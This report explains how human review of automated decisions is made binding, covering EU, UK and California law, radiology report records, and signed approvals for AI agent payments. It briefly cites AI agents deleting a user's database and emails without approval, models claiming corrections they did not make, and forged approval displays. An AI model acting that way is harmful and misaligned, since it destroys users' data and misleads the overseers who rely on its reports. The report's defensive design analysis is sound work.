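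The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

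Having a bank employee issue the refusal therefore doesn't by itself make it a human decision. If the benefits agency bought its assessments from a contractor and its reviewers followed them nearly every time, the contractor's assessment might be the decision, even though a reviewer signed each refusal. The court didn't say how often reviewers must follow the assessments for this to happen, and a percentage alone would be a poor test. Reviewers may agree with 99% of a contractor's assessments because 99% are correct, or because they have stopped reading them.

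### Uber's reviewers

Two Dutch courts considered the same description of a human review and reached opposite conclusions. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them, which would breach Article 22.

Uber described a two-step process, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Software called ERAF first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts and circumstances beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. The law firm De Clercq notes that they had to be unanimous.

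In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that the court found there had been human intervention because two employees made the final decision. The drivers appealed.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. Uber said people on its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. The judges wanted evidence of what those people had done and didn't find it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber had not shown that the investigation was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

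Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side, and the messages that closed their accounts contained no details of the alleged fraud. Uber also gave no examples or figures for other drivers. It could have helped its case by showing that the team sometimes spoke to a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, and used that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

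The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible. The evidence is fairly thin, since an interviewer can lack the power to change the result. But it was about his own case, and the other three files contained nothing similar.

Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the court rejected Uber's review on the facts. The judgment doesn't rule out a process with two reviewers and a fraud detector. Another company with the same process might win if its records showed which documents the reviewers opened, what they concluded and how often they cleared drivers the software had flagged.

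The case also casts doubt on how much two names in a log can prove. On paper, Uber's process resembled the AI Act's rule for biometric matches in requiring two trained people to agree. If a log had identified them, the drivers would have known whom to ask, but not whether either person had done more than accept the software's finding.

The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions, and rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding all of it. Uber did not comply in full. In October 2023, the district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, with €4,000 more for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. (ADCU is the union that supported the drivers.)

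Metikoš also criticises the court's holding that this right to information covers only solely automated decisions. A company that shows meaningful human involvement therefore avoids both Article 22 and the duty to explain how its algorithm works, even if the algorithm was crucial to the result. A driver may need the information to show that the human review was not meaningful, but he is entitled to it only if that is the case. The court eased this problem by expecting Uber to substantiate its own account. Metikoš would prefer the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

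The Dutch data protection authority later took up a broader complaint that a French human rights group had brought for more than 170 drivers, and fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in two kinds of decision. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently.

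Uber said that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. It also said that the temporary blocks were usually brief and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to the part of the report carried by Euronext. The two sides disagree about whether a review took place at all, at least for permanent deactivations, whereas the 2023 case concerned the quality of a review.

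The temporary blocks may matter more to anyone designing an override, because a human review before the final decision does not cover an automatic step that has already stopped someone's income. If the benefits agency let its software suspend payments until a reviewer decided, the suspension could itself count as a decision.

The Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 said that human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Under the second requirement, an operator whose reviewers have never rejected anything would have to explain why. A planned experiment could show whether the reviewers catch mistakes.

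### The UK: a person afterwards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A company used to need one of the three exceptions before it could let software alone make a significant decision. Now it can generally do so if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards.

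The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. A decision on a benefits claim that mentions a disability could fall under those limits.

For most other decisions, the law now allows human involvement to come after the decision. A lender can refuse an applicant automatically and have a person review the refusal only if the applicant asks. By then the refusal has taken effect, and many people never ask. If 5% of 10,000 refused applicants request a review, 9,500 refusals stand without any human having seen them. This is lawful if the safeguards are in place, but the lender could not truthfully claim that a person decides each application.

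Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. This is close to the concern in the SCHUFA case, because the more a score determines the result, the less the reviewer is likely to have contributed. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

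The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), set out a more practical test in its guidance on AI, which it wrote under the old Article 22. Reviewers should check the system's recommendation and not apply it routinely. They should be actively involved and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should also weigh and interpret it, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. The guidance doesn't bind a court, but an operator that ignores it will find it hard to show that its reviewers' involvement was meaningful.

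In the benefits office, a reviewer who sees only the model's short reason for a refusal would probably fail this test. She can reject the refusal, and the enforcement point will carry out her decision. But if the payslip that proves the claim is in a system she cannot open, she has little basis for disagreeing with the model. Giving her access to the whole file costs more than adding a "reject" button, and it slows her down.

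### California: a clinician must decide

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower and, within its field, stricter. It applies when health insurers use AI or other software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

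The law also requires this person to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and her individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators must be able to inspect it. Under California's rules on such reviews, a written denial to the treating doctor must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call that person and ask about the patient, and a reviewer who never opened the file would struggle to answer.

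Under this law, software can approve a treatment without a clinician, but it cannot refuse one. The benefits agency's promise has the same asymmetry, which puts the human effort where a mistake would hurt the patient. The software may not delay care either, and reviewers have statutory deadlines. Without these limits, an insurer could comply with the ban on automated denials by leaving requests in a queue until patients gave up.

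A professional licence doesn't guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to help deny more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this description and said the system did not use AI. If the figures are right, a licensed physician signed every denial, but nobody could read a patient's history in that time. Senate Bill 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the history, so a signature alone would not meet it, but someone would still have to find out how long the reviewer spent on the claim.

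### What each rule requires as proof

The rules differ both in what the person must do and in what an operator should be able to produce if someone challenges it.

| Rule | The person's part | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system | The system's design and instructions, and the deployer's assignment of trained people with authority |
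| AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 12(3) | Two people separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | A log that identifies the people who verified the match |
| GDPR, Article 22, as applied to Uber | Influence the decision, with the authority and competence to change it | What the reviewers did in the claimant's own case |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Be meaningfully involved, or be available afterwards to someone who contests the decision | What the reviewers considered, or proof that the safeguards work |
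| California, SB 1120 | A competent, licensed clinician decides after considering the patient's history | The name of the responsible professional, and records of what that person considered |

Suppose one reviewer in the benefits office confirms all 400 proposed refusals in a six-hour day. That gives her 54 seconds for each, although a proper review takes six minutes. She is trained, she has full authority to reject a refusal, and the gate would have held the letter for any refusal she rejected. The agency has a good case under Article 14(4) of the AI Act, though whether it met its duty to support her properly is a separate question. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, it would have to explain what she could have learned about a claim in 54 seconds. A court that followed the Uber ruling would probably ask to see a refusal that she had rejected.

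The agency may no longer have the records it needs to defend a refusal in court. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but the Uber drivers waited more than two years between the first judgment and the appeal. An agency that deletes its logs after six months could meet that minimum and still have no evidence when a case is heard. It would need to keep a record of each decision, including what the reviewer saw and what she changed, for as long as a claimant can challenge it. Even a complete record would not show whether the system would have obeyed her if she had overruled it.

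## How does a confirmation or correction become part of the system's state?

When the reviewer in the benefits office clicks "reject", the software stores an entry with the claim number, her name, the time and the word "rejected". The effect of her click depends on which programs later read that entry.

### Logs and state

A reviewer's confirmation or correction becomes part of the system's state, the stored data that a system reads to decide what it does next, when the program that acts on the model's proposals reads it before acting. For example, a program that sends refusal letters could look for a reviewer's entry before each letter and send nothing unless it finds "confirmed". If the program instead works from the list of the model's proposals and never opens the reviewers' entries, a reviewer's rejection is only in a log. The letter still goes out that evening, even though an auditor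 can find the rejection a year later.

The entry can be identical in both cases, so an inspector cannot tell them apart just by reading it. She can test it by having an engineer confirm a dummy refusal, delete the confirmation and let the letter program run. If the letter still goes out, the entry was only a log.

One file can also be both a log and part of the system's state. Some systems never change existing entries but only add new ones, and they work out the current position from the whole list, much as a bank works out a balance from deposits and withdrawals. Such a list is part of the state if the software reads it before acting.

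### From proposal to effect

Engineers often describe this kind of process as a state machine, which is a list of the conditions an item can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. A binding gate needs five conditions:

- *proposed*: the model has produced an output and nobody has decided on it
- *confirmed*: a reviewer has accepted the output as it stands
- *corrected*: a reviewer has replaced some or all of it
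- *rejected*: a reviewer has refused it
- *effective*: the approved content has gone out into the world

Only one party can perform each step. The model can only create proposals. A logged-in reviewer can confirm, correct or reject them. Only the enforcement point can make an item *effective*, and only if the item is *confirmed* or *corrected*.

A short rule can guard the last step. Let *d* be the latest decision on a case and *v*(*d*) the content it approves. This content is the model's text if the reviewer confirmed it, her version if she corrected it, and nothing if she rejected it. The enforcement point may release content *c* if and only if *d* exists, an authorised person made *d*, and *c* = *v*(*d*).

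A weaker rule that checked only whether a reviewer had dealt with the case could let the software send the model's original text even though she had corrected it. The word "latest" is necessary because a reviewer can change her decision. If she confirms an output at 9:30 and withdraws her confirmation at 9:40, only the withdrawal should count at 9:45.

Checking and releasing have to happen as a single step. If the enforcement point checks the decision at 10:00:00 and sends the letter at 10:00:05, a rejection at 10:00:03 comes too late to stop the letter, although the records will show that the rejection came first. Engineers can prevent this by locking the case from the check until the letter is sent. The enforcement point should also read the decision from the main database, since a copy may lag a few seconds behind.

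A crash between the release and the entry that records it is harder to handle. When the software restarts, it finds a confirmed item with no record of its release, so it sends the item again. This does little harm if the item is a letter, but it might do more if it is a payment. A payment system can give each release a unique number, so that the bank ignores a repeat with the same number.

### An AI draft of a radiology report

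Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft reports on chest scans. A radiologist reviews each draft, and the software then sends the report to the doctor who ordered the scan. In one draft, the model places an 8 mm nodule, a small round spot, in the left lung. The radiologist, Dr Rao, sees on the images that it is in the right lung. She corrects the draft, and the software stores three entries.

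| Entry | Points to | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | Scan 4471 | Output 4471-A, from model version 3.2, at 9:14: "8 mm nodule in the left upper lobe" |
| 2. Decision record | Entry 1 | Output 4471-A, from model version 3.2. Decision: corrected. Corrected value: "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe". Reason: "Wrong side, see image 112". Person: Dr Rao. Time: 9:31 |
| 3. Effect | Entry 2 | Report with the text from entry 2, sent to the referring doctor at 9:32 |

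When Dr Rao saves her correction, the case moves from *proposed* to *corrected*. The enforcement point finds entry 2, checks that Dr Rao may sign chest reports and compares the outgoing text with her corrected value. They match, so it sends the report and writes entry 3. If a fault had put the model's draft in the outgoing message, the comparison would have failed and the enforcement point would have sent nothing.

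The corrected value should be the whole text that Dr Rao approved. If entry 2 held only the word "right", a program would have to insert it into the draft, and a summary at the end of the report might still mention the left lung. The model version shows which release made the mistake, which helps if the hospital later finds similar ones. The reason refers to image 112, where the next reader can check the correction in a few seconds.

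The pointers let an auditor trace the report on the referring doctor's screen back to the scan. An effect entry that points to no decision means that something bypassed the gate. If a report went out with no effect entry, the auditor can discover it only by comparing the hospital's entries with what doctors received. Someone with access to the database could also alter the entries afterwards, though cryptographic links between them can make such changes detectable.

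### Why the original stays

That afternoon, Dr Rao compares the scan with an older one, measures the nodule again and gets 6 mm. The software adds entry 4, a new decision that points to entry 2 and supersedes it, and entry 5, which records that an amended report went out. Entry 4 is now the latest decision, so the guard will release only the 6 mm version.

Overwriting "8 mm" with "6 mm" would have left the hospital with one correct report, but it would also have erased the version the referring doctor may already have used to book a follow-up. Her booking would then look like a mistake. Overwriting would also hide how well the model performs. If radiologists correct 40 of 1,000 drafts and each correction replaces the draft, the stored reports will contain none of the 40 errors.

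Keeping old versions creates a risk that someone will read the wrong one. Radiologists often handle a late change with an addendum, a short extra document. DICOM's *Imaging Addendum Report* (2024) leaves the original unaltered and says that the two must be read together. It also notes that some institutions forbid addenda and require a complete revised report. That rule makes sense if a busy doctor might open only one of the two documents.

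### DICOM: a named person verifies the report

DICOM, the standard format in which hospitals store and exchange medical images, also covers structured reports, which hold their findings in coded fields. DICOM's *SR Document General Module* (2026) requires every structured report to have a verification flag. Only a complete report can be marked "VERIFIED", which means that a named person who is accountable for the content has attested to it. The report must then give this "verifying observer's" name and organisation, and the time of verification. The observer's identification code may be left blank, so two radiologists with the same name could be hard to tell apart.

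A correction produces a new document. DICOM's *Modification of SR Document Content* requires a device that changes a report's content or general fields and sends it on to give the changed report a new unique identifier. The verification flag is one of those general fields, so even if Dr Rao had confirmed the AI's draft without changing a word, her verified version would have had a new identifier.

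The new report must also point to any earlier document whose content it includes. DICOM's *Purpose of Reference to Predecessor Report* (2026) supplies codes for the relationship, such as "replaced report" and "addended report". This resembles the pointer from entry 2 to entry 1, but it works only if the hospital stored the AI's draft as a DICOM document, not just inside the dictation software.

The general module also describes the "prevailing final version" as the one with the most recent verification time among those marked both verified and final. This is close to "the latest decision" in the guard, but the description is only a note, and the flag that marks a report as preliminary or final is optional. The field that can name a device as the author is also optional, so a verified report need not show that an AI model drafted it.

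### FHIR: a status that software may not ignore

HL7, a health data standards organisation, publishes FHIR, a standard for exchanging records between programs. HL7's *Resource DiagnosticReport* requires every diagnostic report to have a status, and *Diagnostic Report Status* (2026), from a working version of the next FHIR release, defines the possible values.

The status "preliminary" can be misleading for an AI draft because it means that verified early results are available. "Partial" fits an unread draft better, since it allows for unverified data. *Imaging Diagnostic Report*, a draft profile from IHE, a body that works out how to apply such standards in practice, instead uses "registered" while someone is still composing the report. In HL7's list, "registered" means that nothing is available yet. Both "partial" and "registered" avoid presenting an unread draft as a reviewed one.

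| Stage in the example | DICOM | FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft that nobody has reviewed | Unverified | Partial |
| Dr Rao's version, sent at 9:32 | Verified, complete and final, with her name | Final |
| The change to 6 mm that afternoon | New document that points to the old one | Corrected, a kind of "amended" |

In FHIR, the status "corrected" applies only to a change made after a report became final. Dr Rao's morning correction came before that, so her first report is "final", as it would have been if she had accepted the draft unchanged. The status shows that an authorised person verified the report but not what she did to the AI's draft, so the hospital needs its own decision record.

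FHIR treats the status as a "modifier element", which HL7's *Conformance Rules* define as an element that software cannot safely ignore, because it may change the meaning of everything around it. A program that uses the data must take the status into account, which it may do by rejecting anything that isn't final. A hospital could base its guard on this rule. But programs that only pass whole records along unchanged don't have to check the status, and a badly written program can still ignore it. HL7 warns that conformance guarantees neither patient safety nor data safety.

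The DICOM standard requires a verified report to name the person who verified it. The FHIR standard defines a "final" report as one that an authorised person has verified, but the field that names whoever interpreted the results is optional.

A newer guide, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, requires a label on any record that AI has influenced. The label doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the output, so an unread draft and a report that Dr Rao had largely rewritten would both carry it. An optional, separate provenance record comes much closer to a decision record because it can list the AI system and its version as the author and a person as the verifier.

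### What a signature means

A name and a time don't show what a person meant by signing. A factory supervisor may sign a batch record to show she has read it, while a quality manager signs the same record to release the drug for sale. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this in its rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11. The rule applies mainly to records that the agency's other rules require, such as those of drug manufacturers, and generally doesn't cover a hospital's radiology reports.

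The US federal regulation *Signature manifestations* (eCFR) requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. This information must also appear when someone displays or prints the record. A guard can check the meaning and release an output only if the signature is for "approval" rather than "review".

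Another section of the rule, eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, sets out much of the state machine as legal requirements. Companies must use system checks to enforce the permitted order of steps, where appropriate, and authority checks so that only authorised people can sign or alter a record. A computer-generated audit trail must record the time of each entry and change, and changes may not obscure earlier entries. The company must keep this trail for at least as long as the record. Without the check on the order of steps, the audit trail would only be a log, and the software would not have to act on what people have signed.

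### When the model proposes the same thing again

Dr Rao's correction changes the stored report but not the model. If the hospital reruns the model on the same scan that night, perhaps after a software update, the model may well draft "left upper lobe" again.

The guard stops this draft from taking effect by itself, because the latest decision on the scan approves a different text. But as with a resubmitted benefit refusal, another radiologist might confirm the draft without knowing about the correction, and that confirmation would then be the latest decision. The software can catch the repeat by matching the scan number and the type of finding rather than the words, since the model may now write "nodule, left lung apex". It can then show the new draft next to Dr Rao's correction and her reason.

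The hospital could go further and block every repeated draft for good. That would save the radiologists time but make a reviewer's mistake permanent, and Dr Rao could be the one who confused left and right. A reasonable compromise is to discard a repeated draft if the images and other inputs are unchanged and it contains no new reason, and to send any other repeat to a person who can see the earlier decision.

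Other programs need the same protection. Next year's scan will have a new number, and the model may receive last year's report for comparison. If the archive supplies the superseded draft, the new output will be based partly on the old mistake. Programs that request an earlier report should therefore receive its current version unless they request the history.

The hospital might also retrain the model on its radiologists' corrections. This could reduce such mistakes in future scans, but it can't guarantee anything about this one.

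### Corrections in a conversation

Many people now correct an AI system by typing a message to it. Dr Rao might tell a reporting assistant that the nodule is on the right, and the assistant might reply that it has updated the report. The conversation then contains both her correction and the wrong draft, and the language model uses all of it as input for its next response.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested ten models on conversations in which the user considered a change to a task and then accepted or rejected it. It examined tasks that a model had solved in their original form but failed after such an exchange. When the user had rejected the change, about 60% of the failed responses still contained the rejected content. When the user had accepted it, about 31% contained the requirement it had replaced. These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure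 how often rejected content returns overall. They suggest that models sometimes treat anything mentioned in the conversation as if it still applied.

A model's acknowledgement of a correction is weak evidence that it made the correction. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections in coding tasks but changed their work accordingly in only 86.4%, so in at least 7% of cases a model accepted the correction but didn't carry it out. In writing tasks, the pattern reversed: models acknowledged 84.0% of corrections and revised their work in 94.3%. Dr Rao would therefore learn more from rereading the report than from the assistant's reply.

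The same study tried several remedies, including a summary of the conversation, step-by-step reasoning and an explicit ledger of the current state, but none fully removed the influence of the superseded content. If only the model reads the ledger, it can still write a response that doesn't match it. In the hospital's design, the enforcement point also reads the decision record and compares it with the outgoing text.

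Compaction is a further problem in long conversations. Summer Yue blamed it when an agent deleted her emails. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. A correction such as "don't put it on the left again" is the kind of instruction at risk. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example similar to Yue's, in which an agent deletes ten emails without approval after compaction.

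*Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting such constraints and keeping them separate from the summary. That should help the model follow them for longer, though they are still text that the model has to interpret. Corrections may also work better when they identify the error, as in "The side is wrong in the second sentence", than when they only say "please check this again". *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models were poor at correcting their own errors without outside feedback but could often fix an error when given its location.

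### Deleted items on a credit report

US law has dealt for decades with errors that come back after they are corrected. Credit reporting agencies collect data about people's debts from banks and other "furnishers", who typically send new data every month. If an agency deletes a debt that a consumer never owed, the bank's next file may contain it again.

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a consumer reporting agency must normally investigate an item that a consumer disputes within 30 days, free of charge. If the agency finds the item inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it, it must promptly delete or modify the item and notify the furnisher.

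The agency may not reinsert a deleted item unless the furnisher certifies that the information is complete and accurate. If it does reinsert the item, it must notify the consumer within five business days. It must also tell her in writing who was involved and that she may add a statement disputing the item. The agency must maintain reasonable procedures to keep deleted items from reappearing without this certification. In practice, it can hardly do so unless it keeps a record of what it deleted, because it would otherwise be unable to recognise the false debt in next month's file.

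The law thus makes someone accountable for restoring an item, which could otherwise happen without notice. But it has weaknesses as a model for AI systems. The party that certifies the item is the one that supplied the error, and the consumer is told only afterwards, when a lender may already have seen the item. The hospital equivalent would be letting the AI model restore its own draft if it reported high confidence. A stricter version would require a person to approve the return beforehand.

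The statute also contains something close to an advisory override. If an investigation doesn't settle the dispute, the consumer may file a short statement, and later reports must normally note that she disputes the item. The item stays in the report, and a lender can read the note and still refuse the loan.

Another difficulty is that deleting an item from the agency's file doesn't change reports that people have already received. If the consumer asks, the agency must notify any recipient she names who received the item within the past six months, or within the past two years if the report was for employment purposes. A hospital has the same problem when a doctor has saved the 8 mm report, so HL7 tells programs that receive diagnostic reports to take careful note of revisions.

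### Keeping the AI's record and the decision apart

In the radiology example, the decision record points to the AI's output, and the final report may reuse most of the AI's words. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) deliberately keeps the AI's output separate from the human decision. A public agency uses a language model to help assess research grant applications. The model produces a report with a score for each proposal, the reasons for the score and any points of uncertainty. The software digitally signs the report so that nobody can change it unnoticed. A human panel then reads the report alongside the application and decides who gets the money.

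The panel's decision is "recorded separately from the AI output". If the panel thinks a score of 4 should have been 8, the 4 stays in the AI's report and the panel logs its disagreement. Bicakci keeps the two records separate so that the AI system is accountable for what it produced, not for the funding decision, and so that human judgment keeps its legal and normative primacy. The separation also lets an applicant who appeals have an independent auditor check that the approved model produced the report and that nobody altered it afterwards.

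Bicakci would use the disagreements to check the model's quality but not to fine-tune it (train it further on the panel's decisions). Fine-tuning would undermine the guarantee that the agency is using the approved model, since every round of training produces a slightly different one.

The separation suits grants because the AI's report is never supposed to take effect. The panel decides on funding and uses the scores as one piece of evidence, whereas a radiologist's correction produces a new version of the AI's draft. But the design covers only evidence about the AI's report, so the agency would still need a guard that releases money only on the panel's decision. Without one, an official could pay out according to the scores.

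Keeping the records apart also makes it harder to see how far the panel relied on the AI. If the panel follows the scores for 98 of 100 proposals, the log would show the two disagreements but not how the panel reached the other 98 decisions, which could matter to a European court after the SCHUFA ruling. The agency could add the panel's reasons and a pointer to the AI report it saw to each panel decision. Neither record would have to change, and an auditor could at least compare the panel's reasoning with the AI's.

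## How can an approval be tied to exactly what it approves?

Suppose the benefits office also uses an AI agent to prepare rent payments to landlords. The agent proposes paying a landlord, Mr Brandt, €640, and a reviewer clicks "approve". The software stores "Payment 318: approved", with her name and the time. If the agent then changes the amount of payment 318 to €6,400, the approval is still on file. An enforcement point that checks only whether somebody approved payment 318 will send the €6,400.

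Action binding closes this gap by making an approval valid for only one exact action. The hospital's guard did this for radiology reports by comparing each outgoing text with the one Dr Rao had approved. That works where one organisation stores both texts. But when an agent buys something from a shop with a bank's card, the shop and the bank can't see each other's databases, and neither has much reason to believe the agent's claim that its user agreed, so they need an approval they can check themselves.

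### Dynamic linking

For many online payments, European banks already have to tie the payer's approval to the details of the payment. The bank must usually check the payer's identity by at least two independent means, such as her phone and her fingerprint. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Any change to either must make the code invalid.

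An ordinary one-time code shows only that the payer has her phone, so a fraudster who obtains it could use it for a different payment. A linked code works only for the payment she agreed to. The bank must also protect the information on her screen throughout the process, since a code tied to €6,400 doesn't help a payer whose screen shows €640.

The link covers only what goes into the code. For a batch of payments, the article requires a code specific to the total amount and the payees. If a payer approves €640 for one landlord and €500 for another, swapping the amounts changes neither the total nor the payees, so a code that met only this minimum would still be valid. Hardware can also limit what goes into the code. A question put to the European Banking Authority (EBA) concerns devices that accept only digits and so can't calculate a code over a full account number that contains letters.

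### From a payment to any action

The same idea works for anything an agent might do, provided that software can write the action down precisely. It takes five steps:

1. Software outside the model writes the proposed action in a standard form, with a unique number and an expiry time, and computes its hash.
2. Trusted software displays that same action to the reviewer.
3. If she agrees, her device signs the hash with her secret key.
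4. The enforcement point computes the hash again from the action it is about to run, and checks her signature against it.
5. If the signature matches, the number is unused and the approval hasn't expired, the enforcement point marks the number as used and runs the action.

Let *N*(*a*) be the standard form of action *a*, and *H* the hash function. The reviewer's device signs *H*(*N*(*a*)), producing a signature *s*. When the agent later asks to run an action *b*, the enforcement point runs it only if *s* is a valid signature on *H*(*N*(*b*)). If *b* differs from *a* in any field of the standard form, the hashes differ and the check fails.

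The standard form is necessary because a hash depends on the exact characters. "€640" and "640.00 EUR" are the same amount but have different hashes, so a harmless change of format would void the approval. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google's protocol, for example, stores amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so $279.99 is always 27999.

In the benefits office, the standard form might contain Mr Brandt's name and account number, 64000 cents, the currency, the number 318 and an expiry time of 17:00. The reviewer signs the form's hash at 15:10.

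| What happens after she signs | What the enforcement point finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The amount changes to €6,400 | Her signature doesn't match the new hash | No payment |
| One digit of the account number changes | Her signature doesn't match the new hash | No payment |
| The expiry time changes to 23:00 | Her signature doesn't match the new hash | No payment |
| The agent submits the payment twice | The signature matches both times, but the second time number 318 is already used | One payment |
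| The agent submits the payment at 17:05 | The signature matches, but the approval has expired | No payment |
| The budget code changes, which the engineers left out of the standard form | The signature matches | The payment goes out under a budget code she didn't approve |

The signed text includes the expiry time and the number so that the agent can't extend or reuse an approval by editing them. The last row has the same weakness as the batch payments. Engineers have to decide which fields matter, and any field they leave out can still be changed.

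This is harder for agents that run commands. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database, it ran a short command that applied a destructive change to the live data. A reviewer who signs the hash of such a command fixes its wording but perhaps not its effect, which can depend on files the agent can edit afterwards. The standard form should therefore include the hashes of those files, or the full list of changes to the database. One gap in the Replit incident, according to a lecture at UT Austin, was that no human saw the exact change before it ran. The lecture proposes binding an approval to the hash of a prepared action.

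### What a passkey signature shows

A reviewer can sign with a passkey, which many people already use to log in without a password. A passkey is a pair of keys for one website. An authenticator, such as a phone or a small USB device, holds the secret key, and the website has the public key. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) summarises how passkeys work under WebAuthn, the web standard for them. The website sends a value called a challenge, and the authenticator signs it together with a counter and two flags. One flag records that a user was present, for instance because she touched the device, and the other records that the device verified her, for instance by fingerprint or PIN. The browser, not the user, supplies the site's address, so a fake site can't obtain a signature that the real one would accept.

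At login, the challenge is normally a random number. When a reviewer approves an action, the software sends the action's hash instead. A valid signature shows that someone used the reviewer's passkey on that exact hash, and the flags show whether the device checked a fingerprint or PIN. The signature can't show that she read or understood the action. If a colleague knows her PIN, it may not show that she approved it herself.

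The authenticator also signs data that it doesn't display. It receives a hash, which nobody can read as an amount or a payee, so the reviewer relies on other software to see what she is approving. If the agent controls that software, her screen could show €640 for Mr Brandt while her device produces a valid signature on the hash of a €6,400 payment. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts and made the displayed action differ from the one that ran.

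The remedy is a trusted display, which is software that the agent can't influence and that produces both the on-screen text and the hash from the same data. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls this a "trusted surface" and requires it to run on deterministic code, without a language model. *OASNT* (2026), a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has the user's own device render the text, obtain her approval and sign.

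Even an accurate display can be hard to check. A German account number has 22 characters, and few reviewers would notice one wrong digit. The benefits office could add a line such as "You have never paid this account before", which its software can work out from past payments.

### Signed mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, in April 2026, and a FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop it further.

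The protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Suppose the agent has found a $199 pair of trainers. The shop signs a "checkout", which contains the item, the price and the terms. The agent then prepares two "mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment, each containing the hash of the signed checkout. It passes them to the trusted surface, which shows them to the user, confirms her identity and signs them.

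From then on, the agent only carries messages. It takes the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, which checks the mandate and returns a payment token. The agent takes the token and the purchase mandate to the shop, which compares the purchase mandate with the current cart. If the price has risen to $209, the checkout has a different hash and the mandates no longer match it. The shop's signature also protects the buyer, because the shop can't later deny that it offered the trainers for $199.

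No company needs to see everything. The shop checks what the user is buying. The card company and the payment processor check the payment, and they receive the checkout's hash but not the list of items. A hash alone might not keep the items secret, since someone could hash every likely cart at the shop and look for a match. AP2 therefore requires the shop to use a signature scheme with a random element, so that nobody can reproduce the hashed text by guessing. In a dispute, someone can combine the two mandates and their receipts to check that they all refer to the same purchase.

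However, the "user's" signature doesn't have to come from the user. In one version of the protocol, the trusted surface signs with a key that belongs to the agent's provider, and shops and banks accept it because the provider is on a list they trust. One example in AP2's documentation is labeled "agent-provider-key-1". The provider may also run the trusted surface. A bank can then verify that the provider vouches for the user's approval, but it has no signature from a key the user controls.

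### Who can check the other designs?

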